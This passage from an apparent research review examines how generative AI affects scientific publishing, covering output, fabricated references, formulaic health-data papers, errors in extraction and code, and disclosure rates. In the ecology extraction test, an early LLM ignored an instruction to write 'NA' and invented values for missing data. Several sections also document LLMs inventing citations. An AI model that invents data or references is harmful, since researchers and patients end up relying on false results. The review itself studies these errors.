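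*GenAI-Assisted Writing and Academic Performance* (Filimonovic, Rutzer and Wunsch, 2025; updated October 2026) also found a large increase, this time in peer-reviewed articles. The study followed 107,418 social and behavioural scientists. Those whose titles and abstracts contained more marker words than before published 19% more than similar colleagues in 2023, 42% more in 2024 and 72% more in 2025. Some of this difference could again come from how the researchers identified users, since someone who published nothing after 2022 couldn't show a rise in marker words. The study doesn't cover computing, medicine or environmental science.

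### Good prose and good work

Editors often have to judge a manuscript quickly at first, and the writing is one of the few things they can assess in minutes. Relying on it made some sense when clear, sophisticated prose took effort, because researchers who wrote carefully might also have run their experiments carefully. Now an LLM can produce the same prose for a careless study.

Kusumegi and colleagues tested whether writing still indicates a paper's quality. They scored the complexity of each abstract with a standard formula based on word and sentence length. For preprints posted since 2023, they checked whether a journal or conference had published the work by June 2024. More complex abstracts were associated with a higher chance of publication among papers without signs of LLM use, but a lower chance among LLM-assisted papers. The pattern was the same for promotional language.

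The reversal also held for 7,243 submissions to the 2024 ICLR conference, with quality measured by reviewers' scores. It therefore appears in machine learning, in biology and across arXiv. Kusumegi and colleagues give no separate result for environmental research.

The effects are small, though. Among preprints on both arXiv and bioRxiv, after adjustment for field and month, a 20-point higher complexity score for the abstract was associated with about 4% higher odds of publication if it was unassisted and about 4% lower odds if it was LLM-assisted. At ICLR, the same difference was associated with ratings about 0.1 points higher for unassisted papers and 0.06 points lower for LLM-assisted ones, on a scale from 1 to 10. Complex prose was therefore a weak sign of quality for editors even before ChatGPT.

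Another possible explanation for the reversal is that the most complex LLM-assisted abstracts may come from authors who pasted in the model's text and barely edited it. In that case, carelessness would predict rejection, and authors who used an LLM carefully would do fine. Under either explanation, editors can't use polished writing to identify the better papers.

Kusumegi and colleagues worry that if editors stop trusting the writing as a guide to a paper's quality, they will look at the authors' reputations and universities instead. This would hurt many of the people LLMs help most, such as little-known researchers who write in a second language.

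Editors can still recognise some weak papers. Submissions to *Organization Science*, a management journal, have risen by 42% since ChatGPT came out, mainly because of AI-generated text. The journal's *More Versus Better, Part III* reports that editors rejected most of the AI-written papers without sending them to reviewers. The journal's editorial, *More Versus Better* (Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, 2026), covers one journal in one field, so the rejection rate could be very different at a medical or ecology journal.

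LLM users' published papers seem to have improved slightly. Filimonovic and colleagues found that the average prestige of the journals in which these users published rose by about 1%. They counted only accepted papers, so this doesn't contradict the experience at *Organization Science*. LLM users may also be submitting more weak papers that are never published.

In computing, Wang and colleagues describe a system called FARS that produced 166 papers on AI topics from start to finish. In reviews of 140 of them, the average score was 3.17 on a scale like ICLR's, where a 6 means just good enough to accept. Only 11.4% of the papers averaged at least 6. These scores are weak evidence about papers in which a scientist did the research and an LLM improved the English.

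### More citations, fewer topics

*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) is a much larger study of AI as a research method. It covers 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. The researchers trained a language model to recognise papers that used AI from their titles and abstracts, and found 310,957, or 0.75% of the total. Most of these used older machine learning, and the results for the years since ChatGPT are preliminary.

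Hao and colleagues found that researchers who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't, received 4.84 times as many citations, and led their first project 1.37 years earlier. The advantage in papers and citations appeared in all six disciplines studied, including biomedical fields and geology. Hao and colleagues excluded computer science to separate the use of AI from its invention. They also didn't include environmental science as a discipline, although the biology and geology papers cover some environmental research.

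Prolific authors also skew this comparison because they are more likely to have an AI paper by chance. If 0.75% of papers use AI and the choice is random, someone with 10 papers has a 7% chance of having at least one AI paper, while someone with 100 has a 53% chance. Hao and colleagues still found an advantage when they compared scientists with similar early careers, but those careers can diverge later. A well-funded laboratory can also afford both more computing and more staff. The threefold gap is therefore a poor guide to what would happen if a given ecologist started using machine learning.

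Hao and colleagues measured the range of topics by using a model to place each paper in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They took random samples of 1,000 papers and measured the distance from the centre of each sample to its farthest paper. The typical distance was 4.63% shorter for AI papers than for others. AI papers covered a narrower range of topics in all six disciplines and in over 70% of more than 200 subfields. Papers citing the same AI study cited each other 22% less often than papers citing the same non-AI study.

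The 4.63% is a difference between two groups of papers, though the abstract presents it as a reduction in the topics that science studies. AI papers make up less than 1% of the total, so they can't have narrowed science by nearly that much. Some of the difference may also come from shared vocabulary, since a paper on tumours and a paper on earthquakes may be measured as closer together if both abstracts discuss neural networks.

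Still, *When AI Meets Science* found the same tendency by a simpler method. In most fields, the five most common topics had a share of AI-based papers about 20 percentage points higher than their share of other papers. The gap was smaller in computer science. Hao and colleagues think researchers use AI where data are plentiful, and they found little sign that funding or a topic's earlier impact explained the pattern. If they are right, environmental research could tilt towards questions that researchers can answer with satellite data and away from subjects with little data, such as rarely recorded insects.

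It isn't clear that chatbots have the same effect. Kusumegi and colleagues found that authors cited newer work after adopting LLMs, typically by about five months on arXiv and three months on bioRxiv. Adopters also cited more books, but for arXiv and bioRxiv this result disappeared when the researchers compared papers by the same first or last author. The evidence that LLMs broaden scientists' reading is therefore weak, and it concerns what scientists cite, whereas Hao and colleagues measured what they study.

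### Retractions by field

*When AI Meets Science* also compares retraction rates for papers that used AI methods and papers that used other methods, taking account of each paper's year, language and type.

In the health sciences, AI-based papers had higher retraction rates than other papers in every field except veterinary science. Dentistry had the smallest gap among those fields, with 0.92 retractions per 1,000 AI-based papers and 0.44 per 1,000 other papers. In the life sciences, AI-based papers had higher rates in six of ten fields. The exceptions included biochemistry and molecular biology.

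Computer science had no such gap. AI-based papers had the highest retraction rate in only four of the 17 fields in the physical sciences and engineering. Those four included Earth and planetary sciences but not environmental science, so environmental research doesn't follow a single pattern.

*When AI Meets Science* points out that the gaps in retraction rates are largest in fields that use AI methods without developing them. A computer science reviewer may be more likely than a dentistry reviewer to notice that a model was tested on its own training data. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it here, and retraction rates also depend on how hard people look for problems. Computer scientists may retract fewer bad papers, especially those from conferences. More attention to AI papers doesn't seem to explain the gaps in other fields, because those gaps were larger among papers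 with at least one citation.

Mass production could be another cause in medicine, where anyone can run many analyses on publicly available health data. Wang and colleagues cite a study of 3,465 papers based on a US health and nutrition survey, in which 411 effectively repeated other papers. The study doesn't show that AI wrote them, but its researchers showed that AI could produce three reworded versions of a paper, in about two hours each, that plagiarism software did not flag.

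These retraction rates provide very little evidence about ChatGPT, because most of the papers came out before its release and the comparison covers AI as a research method, not AI-assisted writing. Retractions can also take years, so many problems in papers from 2024 and 2025 may not have been discovered yet.

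## What errors does AI use introduce in each field?

Fabricated references are the best-measured AI error because researchers have counted them across millions of papers. They are more common in computing than in biology. Biomedicine has also seen a surge in near-identical papers based on public health data, though nobody has shown how much of the surge LLMs caused. Mistakes in AI-extracted data and AI-written code may do more damage, but they are harder to count because finding one usually requires knowing the right answer.

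### How an LLM invents a reference

A fabricated reference usually looks fine because an LLM produces likely text. It can combine a plausible title, the names of researchers who work on the subject and a recent year into a citation for a paper that doesn't exist. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) adds that later training can make this worse by rewarding confident answers over "I don't know". It cites a 2023 test by Walters and Wilder in which 55% of GPT-3.5's citations were entirely fabricated, compared with 18% of GPT-4's.

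*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) checked 69,557 citations from ten commercial LLMs. The models gave no formal citations in 3,030 answers to prompts that didn't ask for them, so the risk of inaccurate citations comes mainly from asking a chatbot for references. Citations given by at least three models were accurate 95.6% of the time. Newer models did better than older ones at some companies but not at others.

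How often AI invents references also depends on the type of tool. Aaron Tay, head of data services at Singapore Management University's library, tested 100 references from tools that first retrieve real papers and then use ordinary code to verify each citation. Such tools almost never invent a reference.

### Fabricated references by field

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) made the best comparison between fields in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*. They checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from arXiv, bioRxiv, SSRN and PubMed Central. Software looked up each title in two large catalogues, an LLM removed entries that weren't academic works, and a Google Scholar search found some of the titles that remained unmatched. A few real papers still had no match because of formatting errors or poor indexing. That share had been stable before ChatGPT, so the researchers counted only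 the rise above it as fabricated.

By August 2025, the rise in fabricated references had reached 0.39% of all references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv and 0.27% in PubMed Central. Computer science and the social sciences had markedly higher rates than the other fields in the study, which included environmental science, medicine and biology. The comparison is imperfect because the computing figure comes from preprints, while the environmental and medical figures come from journal articles. But peer review doesn't seem to remove many fabricated references. When Zhao and colleagues followed bioRxiv preprints to publication, 85.3% of the fabrications remained in the published versions.

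Heavier use of LLMs probably explains part of computing's higher rate of fabricated references. Across arXiv's subfields, the correlation between estimated LLM use and fabricated references was 0.44, so differences in use account for about a fifth of the variation. Inexperience may also matter. On arXiv, papers with fabricated references had last authors with 62% fewer earlier publications than the last authors on similar papers without them.

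A team led by Maxim Topaz at Columbia University found the same trend in medicine, but far fewer fabrications. Its audit in *The Lancet* covered 2.5 million papers in PubMed Central, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*. The share of papers with a fabricated reference rose from about one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 by early 2026. In one paper on a urological operation, 18 of the 30 references didn't exist. Some fabrications already appear in systematic reviews that inform patient care, according to Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations*, and publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers.

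Topaz's team found about 51 fabricated references per 10,000 papers at the end of 2025. With about 39 references checked per paper, this is roughly 0.013% of references, a twentieth of the rate that Zhao and colleagues found in the same archive that August. The most likely reason is that Topaz's team checked only references with a PubMed identifier, a limitation that Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) mentions. A paper that doesn't exist has no identifier of its own, so the team could find a fabricated reference only if it carried another paper's identifier. The team estimated that 91% of the references it flagged were truly fabricated, but didn't estimate how many it had missed. Zhao and colleagues may have counted a few real papers as fabricated because an LLM had garbled their titles, but this is unlikely to explain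 a twentyfold gap.

Both studies found that fabricated references rose most sharply from mid-2024, long after ChatGPT's release, but they explain the timing differently. Topaz's team points to the months that a journal takes to publish a paper. This delay can't fully explain the timing, because preprints appear almost immediately and fabricated references rose on arXiv at the same time. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the later arrival of AI search and research agents, which collect citations automatically, set off the rise.

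Fabricated references appear much more common in computing conference papers than in the medical audit. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined 17,842 papers from three leading conferences on language technology. The share with at least one fabricated reference rose from 0.28% in 2024 to 2.59% in 2025, and reached 3.7% at the latest conference. Software flagged 2,950 papers with references it couldn't match, and the researchers checked these by hand, judging that only 295 had a fabricated reference. Many of the others were false alarms, for example where the software had misread the PDF. The true share is probably higher, because the search covered only references that mentioned arXiv or the field's own conferences.

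*Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) found at least two likely fabricated references in about one in twenty 2025 papers at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, and USENIX Security, a computer security conference. That is about 23 times the rate Topaz's team found in medicine for the same year, which was one in 458. But Russinovich and colleagues also counted real papers listed with substantially wrong authors, and they didn't need a PubMed identifier to find a fabrication. These differences in method could explain most of the gap, so the nearly twofold gap between arXiv and bioRxiv is a better guide to how the fields differ.

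Better models haven't yet reduced the number of fabricated references in papers. Zhao and colleagues saw no sign of the rise levelling off in 2025, and Topaz's figures were still rising in early 2026. The number can grow even if each model invents a smaller share of its references than the last. If the fabricated share fell from 18% to 6% while scientists took four times as many references from LLMs without checking them, the number of fabrications in papers would still rise by a third.

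Of the papers with fabricated references in Topaz's audit, 91% had only one or two. Topaz told Retraction Watch that a correction may be enough when these are incidental to the findings (*One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis*, 2026). Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, both former editors of medical journals, argue that journals should retract any paper with a fabricated reference. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, thinks the bigger problem is AI-generated citations that point to real sources but are inaccurate, biased or incomplete. Citation errors were common long before LLMs, and about one in four references in medical journals had some kind of mistake.

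### One exposure, one disease

The National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) combines interviews, physical examinations and laboratory tests from about 10,000 people in the United States every two years. Anyone can download the data for free, and R and Python packages automate most of the work. This makes NHANES useful to health researchers, but also to paper mills, businesses that sell low-quality or fabricated papers to people who need publications.

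A formulaic paper relates one exposure, such as vitamin D in the blood, to one outcome, such as depression. The author typically fits a logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of depression change with vitamin D, and adjusts for factors like age, sex and smoking. If the p-value is below 0.05, the author reports an association. The author can then reuse much of the code and text for another exposure or disease. *Papermills as another challenge to research integrity and trust in science* describes how a group could build a grid of variables and search it for significant pairs without a hypothesis.

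At a significance threshold of 0.05, about one in twenty tests of unrelated variables is significant by chance. The 2021–2023 survey has over 700 variables, which make about 245,000 pairs. Testing every pair would give around 12,000 significant results even if none of the variables were related.

Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025), in *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, found 341 papers of this type. There were about 4 a year from 2014 to 2021, then 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in the first nine months or so of 2024. Twenty-eight of the papers reported a link with depression. Suchak and colleagues treated these as if one team had run all 28 tests, and applied the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction, which limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. In simplified form, it is:

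adjusted p = p × m × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m) / k

Here m is the number of tests, and k is the number of results with a p-value at least as low as the one being adjusted. With 28 tests, the sum in brackets is about 3.93. The link between muscle mass and depression had a p-value of 0.008, and 15 results had a p-value that low or lower. The adjusted p-value is therefore 0.008 × 28 × 3.93 / 15, or 0.059, which is no longer significant. Only 13 of the 28 links remained significant after the adjustment.

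The correction is a rough guide, because m should include every test anyone ran, and nobody knows how many went unpublished. If researchers had run 560 tests, chance alone would have produced 28 significant results. But it would have produced fewer than one with a p-value below 0.001, and 12 published results were that low. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the strongest links.

An association can mislead even when it isn't due to chance. Maupin, Suchak and colleagues (2025), in *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era*, cite an NHANES analysis in which the link between low vitamin D and depression disappeared after adjusting for diet quality and food security (reliable access to enough food). Correcting for multiple tests would not have caught this problem. Someone who knows the subject has to notice that a variable is missing.

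Authors can also choose which years to analyse. Ten of 14 papers on one measure of inflammation left out some of the available years. Two of the 14 tested the measure's link with diabetes. The survey had data for 1999–2020, but one paper used 2003–2018 and the other used 2017–2020. Suchak and colleagues couldn't tell whether the authors had picked the years that gave the result they wanted.

### Did LLMs cause the flood?

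The timing only partly supports LLMs as the cause. Single-exposure papers had already jumped from about 4 a year to 33 in 2022, but ChatGPT came out only at the end of that November. Paper mills and the ready-made NHANES packages could explain this first rise without LLMs. The share of papers with first authors in China also rose, from 2 of 25 in 2014–2020 to 292 of 316 in 2021–2024, which could reflect local publishing incentives or a few very productive groups.

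LLMs are a more convincing explanation for the 411 repeated papers that Maupin and colleagues counted and Wang and colleagues cite. Repeats rose from 12 in 2022 to 198 in 2024, while the total number of NHANES papers only doubled. Within one year, journals published six papers on the link between an oxidative balance score and chronic kidney disease. LLMs can reword an existing paper well enough to get past plagiarism software, but the counts don't show how authors produced the repeats.

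Neither study measured LLM use in the suspect papers. Finding marker words in them wouldn't be conclusive, because about half of all open-access biomedical papers in 2024 were written with LLM help, according to an estimate by Holzwarth and colleagues. A better test would check whether formulaic papers contain more LLM text than ordinary NHANES papers by authors from the same countries.

Similar papers use other health data. *Journal of Global Health's Guidelines for Reporting Analyses of Big Data Repositories* raises concerns about genetic analyses of UK Biobank, a large British health database, and about papers that republish extracts from the Global Burden of Disease study. The documented cases are in health research, but many environmental datasets are just as open, so someone could pair any species with any climate variable in the same way.

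### Ecological data that weren't in the source

Ecologists often need to turn hundreds of published reports into one table. In *Testing the reliability of an AI-based large language model*, Gougherty and Clipp (2024) tried this with 100 short reports of tree diseases in new places or on new hosts. They compared the answers of text-bison-001, an early Google LLM, with those of a person new to the data. The model took about 5 minutes and the person took 268.

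| Information | Agreement between model and person |
|---|---|
| Country | 100% |
| Name of the pathogen | 98.1% |
| Name of the host plant | 91.7% |
| Year | 72.1% |
| Coordinates, where the report gave them | 34.0% |
| Share of plants infected | 23.8% |

The last figure understates how accurately the model read numbers. When a report stated the share of infected plants, the model got it right 25 times out of 26. Gougherty and Clipp had told the model to write "NA" when a report gave no figure, but it wrote 100% for 53 such reports.

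A mistake like this could badly distort an analysis. Across all hosts and places, the model supplied 95 values that the reports didn't contain. If the 26 real values averaged 30% and the 95 false ones were all 100%, an ecologist who used the table without checking it would calculate an average infection rate of 85% instead of 30%.

Many of the coordinate errors came from converting degrees and minutes to decimals. At 16 locations, the latitude was off by an average of 0.14 degrees, or about 15 kilometres, which could be enough to match a mountain forest with the climate of the valley below. One report apparently contained the wrong longitude. The person noticed that it put the disease outside the right country, but the model copied the error.

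Current models are far more capable than text-bison-001, so 23.8% is a poor estimate of how they would do. They would probably follow the instruction about missing information much more often. But the test was easy in some ways. The reports were about as long as an abstract, and Gougherty and Clipp knew in advance that the reports contained most of the relevant information. A full article with several sites, years and tables gives a model more chances to pick the wrong number. Gougherty and Clipp published their script, so rerunning the test on a newer model would be quick.

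Missing values cause problems in code as well. In the wildfire project that King and colleagues describe, the team repeatedly had to decide how to treat gaps in its map layers. If a script reads a gap in a satellite image as zero vegetation, for example, it will run normally but show a bare hillside where there may be a forest.

### Code that runs but is wrong

When AI-written code crashes, the user finds out immediately, and a coding agent can often fix it. Code that runs but gives a wrong answer is more dangerous. King and colleagues warn that an LLM suggests code and statistical methods because they fit patterns in its training data, without checking whether the methods' assumptions hold for the user's data. An ecologist might get a working script that treats 50 measurements from one lake as if they came from 50 lakes, which would make the result look much more certain than it is. The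 wildfire team also found that, in long sessions, the model failed to retain earlier fixes and proposed complicated workarounds.

In machine learning, a common error is leakage, where information from the test data gets into the training data. Researchers train a model on some examples and test it on others to see how well it handles new ones. Suppose a model gets 70% of new examples right, but has memorised a fifth of the test examples because they were also in its training data. It would score 76% (0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 100), which might be enough to beat the previous best model.

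Leakage can be hard to spot. For example, a script may fill gaps in a dataset with the overall average before splitting it into training and test data. The training data then contain a little information about the test data, and nothing in the output looks wrong. Medical researchers can make a similar mistake by putting one scan of a patient in the training data and another in the test data, and ecologists can do the same with two photographs that a camera took seconds apart. Computing is probably the most exposed field, because a paper's main result is so often a test score.

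The error rate of AI-written research code is much harder to measure than the rate of fake references. Researchers can check whether a reference exists, but O'Brien and colleagues point out that some scientific software has no known correct output to compare with. In their survey, scientists who made less use of practices such as testing and code review tended to feel more productive with AI, as did inexperienced programmers. This doesn't show that their code was worse, but they are probably the least likely to notice if it was. O'Brien and colleagues also cite a randomised experiment by Anthropic in which using an AI assistant impaired programmers' ability to understand, read and debug code.

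### Results that nobody measured

Some computing papers contain numbers that didn't come from any experiment. Shah (2026), in *Self-confessed Fabrications and Rise of TBDs*, lists 20 submissions to the ICLR 2027 conference and more than ten arXiv papers that still contain placeholders. About half of the submissions contain invented or provisional numbers, with a note saying so. One note reads "All numerical results are hypothetical and must be replaced with actual experimental results." Most of the other submissions have blanks or entries marked "TBD". The abstract of one arXiv paper reports a 100% success rate on a set of proofs, but the caption of the supporting table attributes the results to a "planning scenario".

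An LLM that drafts a paper before the experiments are finished could easily produce a table like this. But people also use placeholders, and Shah says the notes don't establish whether AI was involved. The list also doesn't show how common such tables are, because Shah searched automatically for telltale phrases and checked only some of the matches by hand. The search would also miss anyone who deleted the note but kept the numbers, since their table would look like any other results.

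### Which errors can a machine find?

The table sorts the main errors by what it takes to find them. The last column is partly based on judgment, since few studies have tested for the same error in both old and new models.

| Error | How to find it | Where it is best documented | Effect of newer models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated reference | Search for the title | Computing and biomedicine | Some models invent fewer, but papers contain more |
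| Code that crashes | Run it | All fields | Coding agents fix many crashes |
| Repeated paper | Search for the same exposure and outcome, then read both papers | Biomedicine | Probably easier to produce |
| Real paper cited for the wrong claim | Read the cited paper | All fields | Remains even in tools that retrieve real papers |
| Value invented for missing data | Compare with the source | Environmental research | Probably fewer |
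| Chance result or missing variable | Ask a statistician or subject expert | Biomedicine | Unclear |
| Leakage, or code that runs but is wrong | Read the code and rerun the analysis | Computing | Unclear |
| Invented result | Ask for raw data or repeat the measurement | Computing | Probably easier to produce |

Computing has more errors that software can detect. It has a higher rate of fabricated references, and its heavy use of coding agents must cause many crashes, which the agents then repair. Computing also has an advantage in finding errors that are harder to detect, because another group can often rerun an experiment if the original researchers share their code and data.

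Biomedicine has the strongest evidence of errors that take an expert to recognize. A program can find two papers on vitamin D and depression, but it takes some knowledge of nutrition to see why both may be wrong. Biomedical researchers also face forged images, which experienced reviewers couldn't tell from real ones. Checking whether an image is real may require the original tissue or a new experiment.

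Environmental research has the least evidence on how common these errors are. It may have fewer errors than computing, but some would be harder to correct. If an LLM miscopies a river level from a published report, researchers can check the report, but they cannot measure a flood again if a script overwrites the original sensor readings with badly cleaned ones.

Newer models will probably reduce machine-checkable errors fastest, since companies can train a model on tasks where a program checks the answer. They may do little about formulaic papers, because the model often already runs the regression the author asked for and describes the result correctly, and a better model would do the same thing faster.

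## Do authors disclose AI use?

Medical authors seldom disclose AI use. In 2024 and 2025, they disclosed it in about 3% to 9% of manuscripts submitted to three large groups of medical journals, while estimates from word counts suggest that more than half of biomedical papers had LLM help. Computer scientists disclose it far more often, and 64% of submissions to one leading machine-learning conference included a statement about AI. Nobody seems to have published a disclosure rate for ecology or environmental journals.

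### Medical journals

BMJ Group, a British medical publisher, has required submitting authors to say whether they used AI since April 2024. *Self-Disclosed Use of AI in Research Submissions to BMJ Journals* (AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues, 2026) covers 25,114 research manuscripts sent to 49 of the publisher's journals between April and November 2024. Authors disclosed AI use in 5.7% of them. Of those who disclosed it, 87% had used AI to improve their writing and 7.5% to translate. Only 15 mentioned using it to write code, which is hard to believe for 25,114 manuscripts, even in 2024, given how many scientists ask chatbots for scripts.

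That study was one of two research letters on disclosure that the medical journal *JAMA* published in January 2026. The other, by Roy Perlis and colleagues, covered more than 105,000 manuscripts submitted to 13 JAMA Network journals between August 2023 and October 2025. Authors disclosed AI use in 3.3% of them, according to *How Often Researchers Disclose Use of AI in Their Papers* (2026), a news report on both letters. The rate rose from 1.7% to 6.0% over the period. Correcting or refining language was again the main use, at 68% of disclosures, but 7.3% mentioned developing statistical models and 6.3% other data analysis.

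Readers of published articles see even fewer disclosures. Wolfrath, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature*, searched the acknowledgments of 7,251 articles in *JAMA Network Open* from January 2022 to March 2025 and found that 15 (0.2%) disclosed using an LLM for writing. An earlier analysis by Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues, *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI*, found that authors declared AI use in 4.1% of submissions to the same journal between September 2023 and May 2025. The two figures cover different periods and uses, and some declarations made at submission may not appear in the published article.

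### The gap is not a rate of concealment

Holzwarth and colleagues estimated that 52% of open-access biomedical papers had LLM help in 2024. Dividing BMJ Group's 5.7% by 52% suggests that only roughly one user in nine disclosed it. But the 52% is for published open-access papers, and the 5.7% is for submissions to one publisher, including many that it rejected. The dates also differ, because authors often submitted the papers published in 2024 the year before, when fewer of them used LLMs. BMJ Group's manuscripts also had eight or nine authors on average, and the person filling in the form may not know that a co-author used ChatGPT on the discussion section.

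A bigger problem is that disclosure rules commonly exempt language editing. If 52% of papers had LLM help but the rules required only 20% to disclose it, a 20% disclosure rate would mean that everyone had followed the rules.

The American Association for Cancer Research (AACR), which requires authors to disclose AI use, compared disclosed and detected use in the same manuscripts. Pangram's detector flagged 36% of 7,177 submissions from January to June 2025, while authors disclosed AI use in 9% of all submissions, according to Nature's *AI tool detects LLM-generated text in research papers and peer reviews*. At least three-quarters of the flagged manuscripts therefore had no disclosure.

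False alarms can't explain much of this. *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, an earlier AACR study by Evanko and Di Natale, found that the detector wrongly flagged only 0.22% of abstracts from before ChatGPT. However, the detector couldn't distinguish text written by an LLM from text translated or edited by one. The AACR figures are therefore good evidence that many authors don't report AI use when they're supposed to, but they don't show how serious the omissions were.

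Comparisons that use other detectors give very different results. Wolfrath and colleagues used Originality.ai, which flagged 11.3% of the *JAMA Network Open* articles from March 2025. *Variability in Journal and Publisher Policies on Artificial Intelligence Use* (Kelly, Neuner and Sabharwal, 2026) cites another study of ten leading orthopaedic journals, which found AI-generated text in 89.8% of 196 articles, only 1.0% of which disclosed it. Orthopaedic surgeons probably don't use eight times as much AI as other medical authors, though they may well use more. Originality.ai also seems to miss a lot, because it flagged only 6 of the 15 articles whose authors had disclosed LLM help, though some of those authors may have used too little AI to reach its threshold of 10% of the text.

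### Computing and biology preprints

The best evidence on computing comes from *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (Mohapatra and Pruthi, 2026), which used an LLM to find disclosure statements in conference papers. The LLM found them in 64% of 19,525 submissions to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, and in 40% of 3,216 papers accepted at EMNLP 2025, a language technology conference.

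These rates are much higher than in medicine, even though computer science doesn't have stricter rules. BMJ Group requires authors to answer its question about AI use, whereas ICLR encouraged them to add a section on it, and only 35 of the 65 leading computer science conferences have a disclosure policy. Timing explains little of the difference, because the JAMA Network rate was only 6.0% in October 2025, around the time authors were submitting to ICLR. Attitudes may be part of the explanation, since computer scientists in Zhehui Liao and colleagues' survey were more comfortable telling reviewers about LLM use than researchers in biology and medicine were. Seeing a section on AI use in other people's papers may also make disclosure feel normal.

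Disclosure statements can be uninformative even when the disclosure rate is high. Mohapatra and Pruthi found an identical three-paragraph statement in 95 ICLR submissions, and shared authors didn't explain the repetition. According to the statement, an LLM polished the language and had no part in the ideas or experiments. Pangram's detector labels the statement as AI-generated, so the authors may have copied a template that an LLM had written. The statement could still be true of all 95 papers, but readers have little reason to think that anyone adapted it to the work.

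The statements also mostly mention uses that computer scientists consider least important to disclose. Mohapatra and Pruthi asked 109 computer scientists to rate how necessary disclosure was for 21 tasks, from 1 (not needed) to 5 (always necessary). Generating synthetic datasets averaged 4.02 and proposing hypotheses 3.54, while editing a paper for readability scored below 2.5. Of ICLR's disclosures, 96.5% mentioned editing and 2.1% mentioned synthetic data. Far more people use AI to edit a paragraph than to generate a dataset, so this difference doesn't necessarily mean that researchers are concealing other uses.

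Disclosure rates for biology preprints seem to fall between those for medical submissions and computing papers. Epoch AI found that 17% acknowledge LLM use. Zhan and Moore (2026), in *Moving from disclosure to substance in AI transparency*, got a higher figure from an automated search of 10,000 bioRxiv preprints from 2024 and 2025, but their results conflict. They report that the share disclosing any AI use rose from 54% to 58%, while their detailed breakdown finds no disclosure in 69.8% of the preprints, leaving about 30%. They also hadn't checked their most detailed category, a named tool with a stated purpose, against human labels. Epoch AI's 17% is probably the safer figure. Only 2.2% of Zhan and Moore's preprints were classed as naming a tool and stating its purpose, so even authors who name ChatGPT rarely seem to say what they did with it.

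Zhan and Moore include 422 ecology preprints in their sample but don't give a disclosure rate for them. Some environmental societies require disclosure, but nobody has counted how many authors comply. The rate in environmental journals is probably closer to that in medical journals than to ICLR's, because the same large publishers run many journals in both fields, but this is a guess.

| Papers | Period | Share disclosing AI use |
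|---|---|---|
| BMJ Group submissions (AlFayyad and colleagues) | April to November 2024 | 5.7% |
| JAMA Network submissions (Perlis and colleagues' letter) | August 2023 to October 2025 | 3.3% |
| AACR submissions (Nature) | January to June 2025 | 9% |
| *JAMA Network Open* articles (Wolfrath and colleagues) | January 2022 to March 2025 | 0.2%, writing only |
| Biology preprints (Epoch AI) | – | 17% |
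| EMNLP accepted papers (Mohapatra and Pruthi) | 2025 conference | 40% |
| ICLR submissions (Mohapatra and Pruthi) | 2026 conference | 64% |
| Ecology and environmental journals | – | No figure found |

### Do journal policies make a difference?

In January 2025, 3,556 of the 5,114 leading journals that He and Bu studied required authors to disclose AI use. Another 1,529 had no identifiable policy, 27 banned authors from using AI, and 2 allowed it without mandatory disclosure. By October, nearly 800 more journals, most of which previously had no policy, required disclosure, bringing the share to about 85%.

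He and Bu found that AI-assisted text grew just as fast in journals with an AI policy as in those without one, with no significant difference in any of the four broad domains they compared. Most of these policies weren't designed to curb AI writing, although the paper's title says they "fail to curb" it. Nearly all the journals that require disclosure allow AI for writing and editing, so an author who discloses it can use as much as before.

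He and Bu also didn't know when each journal had adopted its policy. A journal that introduced one in December 2024 would count as having a policy throughout 2023 and 2024, which could hide a real effect. A stronger test would compare each journal before and after its rules changed. As a small example, after AACR banned generative AI in peer review, the number of review comments that its detector flagged fell from 46 to 34 in the last quarter of 2023 and then started rising again.

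Disclosure is a fairer measure of whether disclosure rules work. Among 75,172 papers published since 2023, He and Bu found 76 (0.1%) that disclosed AI writing help. The share rose from 0.01% at the start of 2023 to 0.43% two years later, which they see as a sign that policies may be persuading some authors. But about two-thirds of the 76 papers were in journals with a policy, and about 70% of all the journals had one, so on these small numbers, disclosure was no more common where journals required it.

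The 0.1% is probably too low, because He and Bu report disclosures from the methods and acknowledgments, while many journals ask for a separate statement just before the references. In medical education journals, 2.5% of 2,046 empirical articles from January to July 2025 had a disclosure, according to *The Presence and Nature of AI-Use Disclosure Statements in Medical Education Journals*.

He and Bu also estimate that, in early 2025, one paper disclosed AI use for every 40 that showed signs of it. They divided the estimated proportion of AI content by the share of papers with a disclosure. Because they used Liang and colleagues' method, the proportion of AI content is closer to a share of sentences than a share of papers. The ratio would be larger if it counted every paper with some AI text, and smaller if it left out editing that is exempt from disclosure.

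Some rules have become more detailed since then. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors added a section on AI to its recommendations in January 2026, and JAMA Network published new guidance in August on when and how to disclose particular uses, according to NISO's *JAMA Network Releases Updated AI Guidance for Authors* (2026). It's too early to know whether either has helped.

### Why authors stay silent

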